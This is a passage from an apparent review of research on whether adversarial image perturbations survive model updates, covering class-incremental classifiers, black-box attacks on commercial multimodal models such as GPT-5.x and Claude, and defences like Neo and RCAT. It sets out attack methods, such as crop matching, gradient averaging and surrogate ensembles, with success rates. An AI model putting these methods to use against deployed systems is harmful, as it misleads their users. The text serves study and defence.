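The losses accounted for most of the gain. The filter and transformations added 1.5 points on their own and 7.3 when added to the losses. Lowering the filter's threshold from 0.7 to 0.5, which removes more pictures, made the full attack slightly worse.

The 21.64% for the version with neither module equals MI-FGSM's average in the main comparison, so it is probably the same result. MI-FGSM normally computes a separate perturbation for each picture, while SAE computes one for all pictures. The first two rows may therefore differ from the others in more than the missing modules.

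The ablation also doesn't separate the effect of CLIP from that of the first model, but the earlier attacks allow a rough comparison. MI-FGSM, which uses only the first model's gradients, scored 21.64%. UnivIntruder, which uses CLIP with random transformations, scored 32.49%, and SAE, which combines both sources, scored 50.07%. CLIP's features seem to help a perturbation last, but they work much better when combined with the first model's gradients. Those gradients were probably essential on ImageNet-100, where UnivIntruder scored only 2.11%.

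### From bicycles to clouds

The averages hide very large differences between target classes. The next table covers SAE on CIFAR-100 with five of the update methods: Replay, DER, Foster, WA and iCaRL.

| Target class | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 87.20% | 72.64% (Foster) | 99.98% (WA) |
| Skyscraper | 77.37% | 62.35% (Foster) | 89.16% (WA) |
| Train | 69.86% | 36.24% (Replay) | 99.82% (Foster) |
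| Palm tree | 65.24% | 13.52% (iCaRL) | 99.46% (WA) |
| Table | 52.04% | 24.18% (Replay) | 88.79% (DER) |
| Snake | 39.20% | 14.04% (Foster) | 79.73% (WA) |
| Road | 37.12% | 23.04% (Foster) | 62.92% (DER) |
| Rabbit | 28.03% | 15.40% (Replay) | 46.96% (Foster) |
| Shrew | 25.92% | 10.11% (Replay) | 50.19% (DER) |
| Cloud | 18.22% | 3.47% (iCaRL) | 36.76% (WA) |

According to the paper's text, the average is above 50% for every target, but five of the ten averages are below 50%. The 99.98% average for "bicycle" with WA means that the perturbation succeeded on at least 99.8% of pictures at every stage. It was computed on a model that had learned ten classes and still worked almost perfectly on one that had learned 100.

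Liu and colleagues attribute the low rates to confusing semantics and to the model becoming worse at recognizing those classes, rather than to a weakness in the attack. They don't report accuracy for individual classes, which would be needed to check this. Some classes are also hard to target even when the model isn't updated, as "road" was for UnivIntruder.

Similar-looking classes could explain part of the pattern. Rabbits and shrews, which both did badly, resemble the hamsters, mice and squirrels also in CIFAR-100. But CIFAR-100 has four other kinds of tree too, and "palm tree" still reached 99.46% with WA. It reached only 13.52% with iCaRL, so the update method can matter as much as the class.

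### Smaller budgets, other schedules and defences

Several further tests used "skyscraper", the second easiest of the ten targets. Its average fell from 77.37% at a budget of 32/255 to 68.48% at 24/255 and 54.15% at 16/255. Liu and colleagues describe the perturbations as imperceptible but report no test with viewers. In the UnivIntruder study, volunteers who knew the field could usually see a perturbation at 32/255.

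Liu and colleagues also tried two other training schedules on CIFAR-100. The model learned 20 classes at each of five stages in one, and 50 classes followed by ten more at each of five further stages in the other. The average sustained rate was 76.89%. This isn't directly comparable with the 50.07% in the main experiment, because the first model makes up a fifth or a sixth of the average instead of a tenth, and it has already been trained on more of the classes.

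The defence tests covered two update methods, again with "skyscraper" as the target. Input transformations alter each picture before the model classifies it. Feature denoising smooths the network's internal features, and random smoothing classifies many noisy copies of a picture and combines the predictions.

| Defence | SAE's success with Foster | SAE's success with iCaRL | Clean accuracy with Foster | Clean accuracy with iCaRL |
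|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.35% | 70.97% | 71.15% | 75.28% |
| Adversarial training | 51.26% | 41.26% | 58.30% | 61.57% |
| Input transformations | 38.45% | 52.69% | 32.78% | 37.95% |
| Feature denoising | 58.52% | 64.80% | 43.10% | 52.33% |
| Random smoothing | 42.74% | 60.68% | 31.25% | 47.05% |

Adversarial training reduced accuracy the least, and with iCaRL it also weakened the attack the most. Feature denoising lowered iCaRL's accuracy by 23 points but SAE's success by only 6. Clean accuracy without a defence is higher than in the main experiment, where it was 64.89% for Foster and 62.85% for iCaRL, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

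### Why the update method matters so much

The same attack can last or fail depending on how the owner trains the model. The table gives clean accuracy and sustained success for all nine methods.

| Update method | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | CIFAR-100: MI-FGSM | CIFAR-100: SAE | ImageNet-100: clean accuracy | ImageNet-100: MI-FGSM | ImageNet-100: SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetune | 26.23% | 7.29% | 9.38% | 24.91% | 9.80% | 6.04% |
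| Replay | 58.38% | 13.41% | 37.56% | 58.75% | 9.36% | 18.92% |
| MEMO | 71.69% | 21.71% | 52.72% | 71.69% | 16.05% | 32.88% |
| DER | 70.90% | 36.85% | 63.07% | 74.14% | 26.23% | 32.62% |
| Foster | 64.89% | 17.93% | 49.47% | 68.40% | 22.46% | 22.53% |
| WA | 65.54% | 16.51% | 63.51% | 67.39% | 15.05% | 24.09% |
| BiC | 60.39% | 18.95% | 53.14% | 61.58% | 9.48% | 24.70% |
| iCaRL | 62.85% | 17.94% | 36.49% | 57.89% | 11.08% | 21.74% |
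| PodNet | 55.65% | 44.17% | 85.30% | 67.28% | 68.02% | 83.89% |

With Finetune, no attack reached 10% on either dataset, so there is no evidence that any of them lasted beyond the first stage. The clean accuracy suggests this is because the model forgot its old classes. A model that remembered only its ten newest classes could correctly classify at most all the pictures at stage one, half at stage two, a third at stage three, and so on, an average of 29.3% over ten stages. If it correctly classified about 90% of the pictures from the newest classes, the average would be 26.4%, almost exactly what Liu and colleagues measured on CIFAR-100. Such a model almost never gives any picture an old label, so even a perturbation computed on the updated model might not make it predict the target class.

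Targeted perturbations don't necessarily last longer when a model retains more of its knowledge. The correlation between SAE's success on CIFAR-100 and clean accuracy is 0.63 across all nine methods, but −0.13 without Finetune. SAE lasted far longer with PodNet than with any other method, although PodNet is less accurate than all of them except Finetune.

PodNet's distillation is a likely explanation. iCaRL penalises changes in the model's outputs, while PodNet also penalises changes in features at several layers. A perturbation depends on those features, which can change even when the model's outputs on ordinary images stay the same. This explanation fits the finding that perturbations survive fine-tuning best when the layers they disturb hardly change.

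PodNet also compares features with each class by cosine similarity, so a new class can't score higher simply because its weights are larger. That could help the model keep predicting old target classes. WA, which rescales the weights of new classes, had the second-highest rate for SAE on CIFAR-100, but its rate on ImageNet-100 was unremarkable. Liu and colleagues tested neither explanation. A general bias towards old classes can't explain PodNet's result by itself, because unperturbed pictures would be classified as the target no more than about 10% of the time, averaged over the ten targets.

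Other ways of preventing drift might preserve attacks even more directly. Honda (2026, *Adversarial Pseudo replay for Exemplar free Class incremental Learning*) perturbs pictures of new classes towards the average features of old ones, then uses them for distillation, which trains the new model to respond to targeted perturbations much as the old model did. Goswami and Liu (2024, *Resurrecting Old Classes with New Data for Exemplar Free Continual Learning*) use similarly perturbed pictures to estimate how far the old classes have drifted. This works only if the perturbed pictures drift along with the old class. Liu and colleagues did not include either method among the nine they attacked, so it is unclear whether either would make an attacker's perturbations last longer.

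Storing pictures protects less reliably against drift. With Replay and iCaRL, SAE's success became unstable once the model had learned more than about 70 classes. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the fixed size of the memory. A memory of 2,000 pictures, for example, could hold 200 per class at the first stage but only 20 at the last. That decline is gradual, so it doesn't explain why the instability starts at around 70 classes.

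### Why untargeted attacks persist when targeted ones collapse

These results seem to conflict with those of Kim and Lee, who found that untargeted PGD perturbations from the first stage still fooled the final iCaRL model on 70.2% of pictures. In the SAE study, MI-FGSM's targeted perturbations had average success rates between 9% and 20% over the later stages with iCaRL. Both experiments used CIFAR-100 in ten stages of ten classes. The networks, attacks and test pictures differed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but differences in set-up are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

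The answer depends partly on the number of classes. A model that chose at random among ten classes would be wrong 90% of the time and would choose the target class 10% of the time. With 100 classes, the figures would be 99% and 1%.

Even strong targeted perturbations could fail more often as the classifier learns more classes. Suppose the target's score has a 98% chance of beating each new class's score, independently of the others. The target would then beat all ten classes added at the second stage 82% of the time, but all 90 added by the last stage only 16% of the time. Whenever the target loses, the classifier could still give a wrong answer, which would count as a success in Kim and Lee's experiment.

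Whether a targeted attack still works after an update also depends on the age of the target class. Updated models tend to favour the newest classes, a bias that BiC and WA are designed to correct. This bias helps an untargeted attack on a picture of an old class, because the model already tends to give the picture a newer, wrong label. It hinders an attack whose target is one of the ten oldest classes.

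If this account is right, many targeted perturbations that miss their target class still make the classifier give another wrong answer. Kim and Lee's results make that plausible, but their perturbations were untargeted, and targeted ones may behave differently.

However, the number of classes can't be the main cause of the collapse. PodNet's models also learned 90 new classes, and SAE still averaged at least 82% over the later stages on both datasets. In the simplified calculation, that would require the target to outscore each new class about 99.6% of the time. Even MI-FGSM, whose only description of the target is the first model's own output, averaged at least 64% over the later stages with PodNet on ImageNet-100. Drift in the model's features therefore seems to harm targeted attacks more than the growing number of classes does.

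## Do these attacks hold up on successive commercial multimodal models?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to multimodal language models, which accept images and text and answer in text. They release new versions every few months. The success rate of targeted attacks fell sharply between some versions but barely changed or rose between others.

### Making a model describe the wrong picture

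Commercial multimodal models can answer with any text, so the attacker has no list of classes to choose from. The usual test uses a source picture and a target picture. If the source shows a dog and the target shows a ship, the attacker perturbs the dog picture to make the victim model describe a ship.

Researchers ask the victim model to briefly describe the perturbed image and the target image. A second language model scores the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and the attack counts as a success if the score reaches a set threshold.

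The attacker computes the perturbation on public image encoders such as CLIP, without access to any version of the victim model. In the class-incremental experiments, the attacker had the first model's weights, and the experiments tested whether the perturbation survived later updates. Here the attacker starts from none of the victim's versions, so a difference between two versions shows only which one is easier to fool with perturbations computed on public encoders.

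### Why early attacks failed

In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined failed examples from earlier attacks on commercial models. They found that the perturbations followed a nearly uniform distribution, and took this as a sign that the perturbations lacked clear details of the target.

Li and colleagues also counted vague answers, which used words such as "blurry" or "abstract". Depending on the attack, these made up 6% to 21% of failures on GPT-4o, 11% to 29% on Claude 3.5 and 45% to 76% on Gemini 2.0. The paper's text gives only a single share of about 20%, which doesn't show how much the models differed. Li and colleagues concluded that the models either ignored the perturbation or misread it. They did not report how often the models correctly described the source picture in the remaining failures, so the share of perturbations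 that had become benign noise is unknown.

A second finding is better evidence about the cause. Comparing the whole perturbed picture with the target picture produced the highest similarity in the surrogates' embedding space but the lowest success on commercial models. Springer and colleagues saw the same problem with image classifiers, where closeness to a target in one ordinary surrogate transferred poorly to other networks.

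### Why matching parts of the picture helped

At each step, Li and colleagues' own attack, M-Attack, takes a different random part of the perturbed picture, enlarges it to full size for the encoder and compares it with the target. Like UnivIntruder's random transformations, this favours patterns that still suggest the target when they are shifted, enlarged or partly cut off.

Further tests support this explanation. Rotating or shifting the picture also worked fairly well, while changing only its colours did not. Cropping the target picture as well made little difference. M-Attack also combined three versions of CLIP, and success fell by about 40% without this combination.

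M-Attack, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, succeeded on 95% of 100 pictures against GPT-4o, 78% against Gemini 2.0 and 29% against Claude 3.5. AnyAttack, the best earlier attack in the comparison, reached 42%, 48% and 23%.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that random cropping also makes the attack unstable. Vision transformers divide a picture into a fixed grid of patches, so moving a crop by a few pixels changes the contents of every patch. Even when two crops shared most of their area, the cosine similarity between their gradients was often below 0.1, so one step could undo much of the previous step's progress.

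Their attack, M-Attack-v2, averages the gradients from K crops at each step. Suppose each gradient consists of a part that all crops share plus a deviation with variance σ², and the deviations have an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the average is then at most

σ²/K + ρσ² · (K − 1)/K

Averaging over ten crops reduces the variance to a tenth if the deviations are uncorrelated, but only to 28% if their pairwise correlation ρ is 0.2. Averaging leaves the shared part unchanged, so it works much like a majority vote among surrogates. M-Attack-v2 also uses extra pictures similar in meaning to the target, so it depends less on the details of a single photograph.

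People can sometimes see the perturbations. In a test, ten groups of participants correctly identified 42% of the pictures perturbed with a budget of 16/255 and 27.4% of those with a budget of 8/255. They knew that some pictures were perturbed, and at the larger budget they recognised 98% of the clean pictures as clean.

### Comparing versions under one protocol

A fair comparison between versions needs the same images, attack, judge and threshold. The October 2026 paper *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* reports such a comparison, using 1,000 source-target pairs, a perturbation budget of 16/255, a threshold of 0.5 and GPT-4o as the judge throughout.

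The paper introduces an attack, IAU-FOA, which matches the target as a whole and in parts. It groups similar patches in each picture and pairs the groups that correspond best, giving less weight to groups without a good counterpart. It also varies brightness and colour balance while computing the perturbation. The table also includes MPCAttack, another 2026 attack, which combines features from several kinds of encoder.

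| Victim | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.3% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |

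Attack success fell most between GPT-5.5 and the three GPT-5.6 models, by 13 to 21 percentage points for M-Attack-v2 and 8 to 14 for IAU-FOA. It fell much less from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, by 4 to 7 points depending on the attack. It rose slightly from Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.7 Flash and from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. With 1,000 pairs, a difference of about four points could be due to chance, so the Gemini results are consistent with no change.

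The choice of attack mattered at least as much as the model version. IAU-FOA did better on every GPT-5.6 model than M-Attack-v2 did on GPT-5.5. Some of IAU-FOA's decline may come from tuning, because the researchers chose three of its settings by measuring success on six older commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but not on the newer ones. M-Attack-v2 did not have that advantage on the older models and still lost more on GPT-5.6, so tuning can't explain the whole drop.

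These rates don't show how many individual pictures kept working from one model to the next. M-Attack-v2 succeeded on 72.3% of pairs with Opus 4.8 and 66.9% with Opus 5, so at least 39.2% of pairs worked on both, and between 54% and 93% of the successes on Opus 4.8 carried over to Opus 5. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the same calculation gives a range of 0% to 71%. The IAU-FOA paper doesn't report the actual overlap, which someone who had saved only the pictures that worked on GPT-5.5 would need to predict how many would work on GPT-5.6 Sol.

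### From 95% to 21.9%

M-Attack succeeded on 95% of pictures with GPT-4o in the original 2025 paper, but on 21.9% with GPT-5.4 in the IAU-FOA paper. The test changed as well as the model, so these figures alone don't show that newer models have removed most of the danger.

| | 2025 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
| Success threshold | above 0.3 | at least 0.5 |
| Surrogates | three versions of CLIP | three versions of CLIP, DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B |
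| Sample | 100 pictures | 1,000 pairs |
| M-Attack's success rate | 95% | 21.9% |

In the 2026 test, the judge's instructions define a score of 0.3 to 0.5 as the same general theme but a different description, and 0.5 to 0.7 as the same subject with missing details or a different perspective. A success threshold of 0.3 would therefore count a description of a sailing boat as a success when the target was a harbour.

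Measured success rates can also depend on the sample. The IAU-FOA paper tested three attacks on both 100 and 1,000 pairs, using the same six commercial models and the same threshold. Average success was about ten points lower on the larger sample for all three attacks, falling from 63.8% to 53.7% for M-Attack-v2, from 69.0% to 58.9% for MPCAttack, and from 85.5% to 75.0% for IAU-FOA.

In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (May 2026) tested M-Attack on both GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, with 1,000 pairs and a threshold of 0.5. This comparison helps separate the effect of the test from that of the model. The attack succeeded on 68.1% of pairs with GPT-4o and 23.0% with GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.4 result is close to the 21.9% in the later paper.

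About 27 of the 73 points between 95% and 21.9% come from the stricter test, which lowered M-Attack's result on GPT-4o. Another 45 come from replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 under the same test. This split assumes that the model sold as GPT-4o didn't change between the two studies. GPT-5.4 is much harder to attack than GPT-4o, but the difference is smaller than the gap between the two headline figures.

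### Some updates made attacks easier

Wang and colleagues also compared two versions of Gemini and two of Claude. Their own attack, PRAF-Attack, starts with a coarse version of the target picture and gradually adds detail. It also matches features in the surrogates' middle layers.

| Victim | M-Attack | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | PRAF-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.1% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 92.5% |
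| GPT-5.4 | 23.0% | 36.9% | 38.3% | 60.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.2% | 63.0% | 72.9% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 27.9% | 43.8% | 62.5% | 70.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 44.2% | 64.5% | 67.1% | 69.2% |
| Claude 4.7 | 52.7% | 70.2% | 72.4% | 76.5% |

All four attacks became less successful on the newer GPT and Gemini models but 5 to 9 points more successful on the newer Claude. A newer version therefore isn't always harder to attack.

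The attacks with the highest success rates on GPT-4o also kept the largest share of that success on GPT-5.4. M-Attack kept about a third, M-Attack-v2 and MPCAttack kept 44%, and PRAF-Attack kept 66%. Part of this difference arises because an attack counts as successful only if its similarity score is above 0.5. The drop in average score differed much less, at 0.28 for M-Attack and 0.22 for PRAF-Attack. PRAF-Attack started with an average of 0.72 on GPT-4o, so many of its examples could lose that much and still score above 0.5, whereas M-Attack started at 0.54. As in the linear model of decay, an attack that goes well past the boundary can lose more and still succeed.

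Middle-layer features seem to have mattered most on GPT-5.4, the hardest model to attack. In a smaller test with 100 pairs, Wang and colleagues removed the part of PRAF-Attack that selects middle layers. The success rate fell from 69% to 36% on GPT-5.4, but only from 94% to 90% on LLaVA 1.6, an open model. LLaVA gets its image features from a CLIP encoder, so attacking CLIP's final output may be enough to fool it. A model whose encoder is less like CLIP may respond only to features that more encoders share.

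### Stricter thresholds widen the gap

The victim's description can score 0.5 and still miss much of the target picture. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with higher thresholds. On the judge's scale, 0.7 to 0.8 means the same subject and core meaning, and 0.8 to 0.9 means highly related descriptions.

| Threshold | M-Attack-v2 on GPT-4o | M-Attack-v2 on GPT-5.4 | PRAF-Attack on GPT-4o | PRAF-Attack on GPT-5.4 |
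|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.9% | 36.9% | 92.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.6 | 69.5% | 19.7% | 81.4% | 40.8% |
| 0.7 | 59.3% | 13.7% | 73.7% | 31.8% |
| 0.8 | 39.5% | 5.5% | 54.3% | 17.7% |

At a threshold of 0.5, M-Attack-v2's success rate on GPT-5.4 was 44% of its rate on GPT-4o. At a threshold of 0.8, it was only 14%. For PRAF-Attack, the same ratio fell from 66% to 33%. GPT-5.4's responses still often included the target's subject, but they reproduced the details much less often than GPT-4o's did. Even on GPT-4o, PRAF-Attack succeeded on only 20.6% of pairs at a threshold of 0.9.

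For both M-Attack-v2 and PRAF-Attack, Gemini 3.1 was harder to attack than Gemini 2.5, and Claude 4.7 was easier to attack than Claude 4.6, at every threshold from 0.5 to 0.8. Within this range, the choice of threshold affected how large the differences between versions appeared, but not their direction.

Li and colleagues also used a stricter measure in their 2025 paper. They wrote keywords for each target picture, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and checked how many appeared in the victim model's description. In the test where M-Attack scored 95% on GPT-4o, 54% of descriptions matched at least half of the keywords, and 13% matched all of them.

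The judge's instructions in the 2026 papers can also favour the attacker, because they allow a high score when one description contains extra information that doesn't contradict the other. A description that mentioned both the target and the original object could therefore count as a success. Descriptions of unrelated pictures seem to match by accident only rarely, though. In the two 2026 studies that used a threshold of 0.5, an older attack called COA scored no more than 0.2% on any commercial model.

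### Results up to GPT-6

Zhao and colleagues' paper covers a wider range of versions. Its main tests use 100 pairs and a threshold of 0.3. M-Attack-v2 succeeded on 99% of pairs with GPT-4o and on 96% to 100% with GPT-5, depending on how much reasoning GPT-5 used. It succeeded on 60% with GPT-6 Astra and 61% with GPT-6.1 Sol.

GPT-4o judged the results for the older models, and GPT-6.1 Sol judged those for the newer ones. The change of judge is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because M-Attack-v2 still had a success rate of 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 98% on Grok 4.7 under the new judge. The main decline for GPT models therefore seems to have come after GPT-5. The lenient threshold may have hidden a smaller decline before then, since the share of descriptions that matched every keyword fell from 40% for GPT-4o to between 25% and 30% for GPT-5.

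Reasoning gave the models little protection. In the 2025 tests, M-Attack succeeded on 94% of pictures against OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and 95% against GPT-4o. M-Attack-v2 reached 98% on o3, which can zoom in on parts of a picture while it reasons. In one example, o3 identified the central area as uncertain and inspected it, but still gave an answer close to the target. The models reason after the image encoder has processed the picture, so their reasoning may start from the wrong content.

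Changing only the surrogates also had a large effect. When Zhao and colleagues added DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B to M-Attack-v2's CLIP encoders, success rose from 60% to 73% on GPT-6 Astra, from 61% to 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol and from 76% to 83% on GPT-6 Luna. These gains are as large as many of the differences between versions, so researchers who changed surrogates between tests could easily mistake a better attack for a weaker model.

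Smaller perturbations succeeded much less often on these models. M-Attack-v2's success rates on the three GPT-6 models fell from 58–68% at a perturbation budget of 16/255 to 44–51% at 8/255 and 13–20% at 4/255.

Results also varied between tests that appear to use the same default settings. In three such tests, M-Attack-v2 succeeded against GPT-6 Luna 58%, 72% and 76% of the time. The attacked model's answers are partly random, and the judge's scores may vary too. With 1,000 pairs, the success rate was 61% on Luna, 53% on GPT-6 Astra and 52% on GPT-6.1 Sol. A difference of ten percentage points between two versions in a single test on 100 pairs is therefore weak evidence that one is safer.

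### What could change between versions

None of these experiments can show why one version is harder to attack than another. The company may have replaced the image encoder, retrained it, or trained the language model to rely less on faint patterns. It may also have changed how it processes pictures before they reach the encoder, which alone could have a large effect. In the IAU-FOA paper, a filter that replaces each pixel value with the median of its neighbourhood reduced the attack's average success rate on six commercial models from 85.5% to 60.5%, without any change to the models. JPEG compression reduced it only to 80.3%.

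Even when an attack succeeds less often, its failed perturbations may still have some effect, and the average similarity scores give a rough idea of how much. On GPT-5.6 Luna, M-Attack-v2 succeeded on 24.5% of pairs and averaged 0.275 across all pairs. Successes score between 0.5 and 1, so the failures must have averaged between 0.04 and 0.20. If the successes averaged 0.7, the failures averaged 0.14. COA, which almost never succeeded, averaged only 0.02 on GPT-5.5.

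Some of the failed perturbations therefore probably still moved the description partway towards the target. Others may have made the model describe something else, which would score near zero, as would a correct description of the source picture. Comparing each answer with the same model's description of the clean source picture would distinguish these cases, but the judge in these tests compares each answer only with the target.

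## Can defenders rely on model updates to remove old attacks?

Ordinary updates are an unreliable defence. Many perturbations survive retraining and fine-tuning, and some new versions of commercial models were easier to attack than the versions they replaced. An owner can do better by training each new version to have different weaknesses from the last.

### Replacing a leaked model

Someone who steals a classifier's weights can compute perturbations on the stolen copy, so the owner needs a replacement that resists them. Collecting new data to train it may be impractical, since one set of about 10,000 skin-lesion pictures took 20 years to assemble.

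Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Post-breach Recovery*, propose a system called Neo, in which the owner adds different unrelated pictures to every class each time a new version is trained. The class "cat" might include stop signs in one version and a different traffic sign in the next. In practice, an image generator supplies the extra pictures. The classifier still recognises cats, but the extra pictures shift its class boundaries in a way the thief can't predict.

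These shifts alone offer little protection. On average, targeted attacks succeeded 97.2% of the time on the leaked versions and 86.6% of the time on the next version. Neo therefore also has a filter, which compares the new model with every leaked one. If t is the new model's answer for an input x, the filter computes

Δ(x) = the maximum over leaked models j of [J(f_new, x, t) − J(fⱼ, x, t)]

where J is −log of the probability that a model gives to t. Suppose a perturbation raises the target's probability to 99.9% on the leaked model but only 40% on the new one. The difference in loss is then 0.92. For an ordinary picture with probabilities of 95% and 90%, it is only 0.05. The owner rejects inputs above a threshold, chosen so that the filter wrongly rejects, for example, 5% of ordinary pictures.

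At that setting, the filter caught at least 99.3% of adversarial examples after a single leak. A thief with several leaked versions can compute a perturbation on all of them at once, which makes it fit each version less closely. On CIFAR-10, the loss difference fell from 1.62 after one leak to 0.60 after seven, when the filter caught 81% of adversarial examples. Shan and colleagues count a recovery as successful if attacks on the new version succeed no more than 20% of the time. By this standard, Neo recovered from an average of 7.1 to 10.9 leaks, depending on the dataset and attack.

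The extra pictures reduced accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, but that figure excludes the 5% of ordinary pictures that the filter rejects. The filter also has to run every leaked model on every input, so after seven leaks, classifying an ImageNet picture took 91 milliseconds instead of 13.

A perturbation that goes well past the old boundary is more likely to survive an update, but it also fits the leaked model unusually well, which makes it easier for Neo to detect. Shan and colleagues found that Neo withstood more leaks when the attack used a larger budget or more steps. Attacks that deliberately stopped short of the best perturbation transferred less than 36% of the time, and evaded the filter in 37% of the cases where they did transfer. Attackers did better by modifying the leaked models to make their own versions, which reduced the number of leaks that Neo withstood on CIFAR-10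 from 7.1 to 5.4.

In the tests, the thief is assumed to have no good surrogate except the leaked models. The filter could miss an attack such as UnivIntruder, which is computed on CLIP and so might not fit any leaked version unusually well.

### Choosing versions that share fewer weaknesses

Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, try to reduce transfer itself. They start with linear classifiers in two dimensions. Let A₁ be the region of inputs that version 1 wrongly assigns to the target class, and A₂ the same region for version 2. They define transfer from version 1 to version 2 as

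area(A₁ ∩ A₂) / area(A₁)

If the two boundaries slope in opposite directions and cross at a suitable point, the regions don't overlap and no attack transfers. An extra training point can tilt a boundary either way, so two points chosen at random have an even chance of tilting the two boundaries the same way. The owner should choose the points deliberately.

For deep networks, Ding and colleagues pick a point in the original classifier's embedding space, away from the real pictures of every class. They alter generated pictures until their embeddings lie near that point, much as an attacker computes a targeted perturbation, and add the altered pictures to the training data of the class they want to protect. They trained 50 candidate models this way. After each leak, they computed attacks on all the leaked versions together and deployed the candidate that these attacks fooled least often.

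The table shows targeted success on CIFAR-10 only for perturbations that worked on at least one leaked version. The filter comes from Neo.

| Leaked versions available to the attacker | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 1% |
| 2 | 26% | 7% |
| 3 | 35% | 10% |
| 4 | 51% | 20% |
| 5 | 61% | 25% |
| 6 | 71% | 25% |
| 7 | 75% | 22% |

Choosing the extra pictures carefully works very well after one leak, but most of the benefit disappears after seven leaks. The leaked versions give the attacker several surrogate models, and the extra pictures may do little to change the features that every version learns from the shared training data.

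With randomly chosen extra pictures, as in Neo, more than 90% of attacks succeeded from the third version onwards. With the filter, 56% still succeeded after seven leaks, a much worse result than Shan and colleagues reported. One possible reason is that Neo adds pictures to every class, while this comparison protected only one. When Ding and colleagues protected three classes, 49% succeeded.

Accuracy fell from 92.1% to 91.4% on CIFAR-10 and rose from 88.7% to 90.5% on skin lesions, perhaps because the extra pictures made up for a small training set. The main drawback is having to train 50 candidates, which took too much computation for the researchers to try on ImageNet.

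### When a more robust model is weaker on some pictures

An update can also create weaknesses that the old model didn't have. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues distinguish two kinds in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*. A negative flip is a clean picture that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. A robustness negative flip is a picture for which a strong attack failed against the old model but succeeds against the new one.

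Here is an invented example with 100 pictures:

| | New model resists | New model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model resists | 56 | 4 | 60 |
| Old model fails | 9 | 31 | 40 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

Robustness rises from 60% to 65%, but an attacker can now succeed on four pictures that were safe before. The robustness negative flip rate is 4%.

The researchers compute a fresh attack on each model, so this rate measures how often an attacker who failed on a picture before the update would succeed by trying again. It doesn't show whether old perturbations still work.

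Angioni and colleagues took seven published CIFAR-10 classifiers, all trained to resist attacks with a budget of 8/255, and considered every way of replacing one with a more robust one. Between 2.5% and 6.3% of pictures were robustness negative flips, meaning that the old model resisted attacks on them but the new one did not. In the worst case, 7.2% of pictures became safe and 6.3% became vulnerable, so the share of pictures that the model resisted attacks on rose by only 0.9 percentage points, from 58.45% to 59.35%.

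Their remedy, robustness-congruent adversarial training (RCAT), fine-tunes the new model on perturbed pictures x′. For each one it minimises

γ · J(f, x′, y) + α · D(f, f_new) + β · r · D(f, f_old)

where D is half the squared distance between two models' logits for x′, and r is 1 if the old model classifies x′ correctly and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards the correct answer, and the second keeps the model close to the new version it started from. The third pulls it towards the old model, but only where the old model was right. The three weights add up to 1.

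The next table averages the results for ten CIFAR-10 updates and four ImageNet updates. Positive-congruent training (PCT) is an earlier method that pulls the new model towards the old one using only clean images.

| Update method | CIFAR-10: negative flips | CIFAR-10: robustness negative flips | ImageNet: negative flips | ImageNet: robustness negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replacement | 2.9% | 4.9% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
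| PCT | 1.3% | 16.0% | 2.4% | 20.8% |
| RCAT | 1.9% | 4.7% | 2.2% | 1.9% |

On CIFAR-10, RCAT removed about a third of ordinary negative flips but hardly any robustness negative flips, and it slightly increased the latter in three of the ten updates. On ImageNet, it removed about a quarter of the robustness negative flips. PCT made the new models more accurate and reduced negative flips, but it also removed much of their resistance to attack, which owners could miss if they check updates only on clean pictures.

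### Adapting to new kinds of attack

In Kim and Lee's experiments and in the SAE study, training on perturbed pictures weakened old perturbations but did not stop them. This training also prepares a model mainly for the kinds of attack its owner already knows. When a new kind appears, the owner can fine-tune the model on it, but the model may then lose its resistance to the earlier ones.

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) measured this forgetting on CIFAR-10 in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. They started with a model trained against perturbations of limited length, then fine-tuned it on three more attacks in turn: StAdv, which distorts the positions of pixels; an attack that limits the change to each pixel value; and ReColor, which shifts colours.

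To reduce forgetting, they added a penalty to the training loss:

λ · the average over pictures of [max over x′ of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂]

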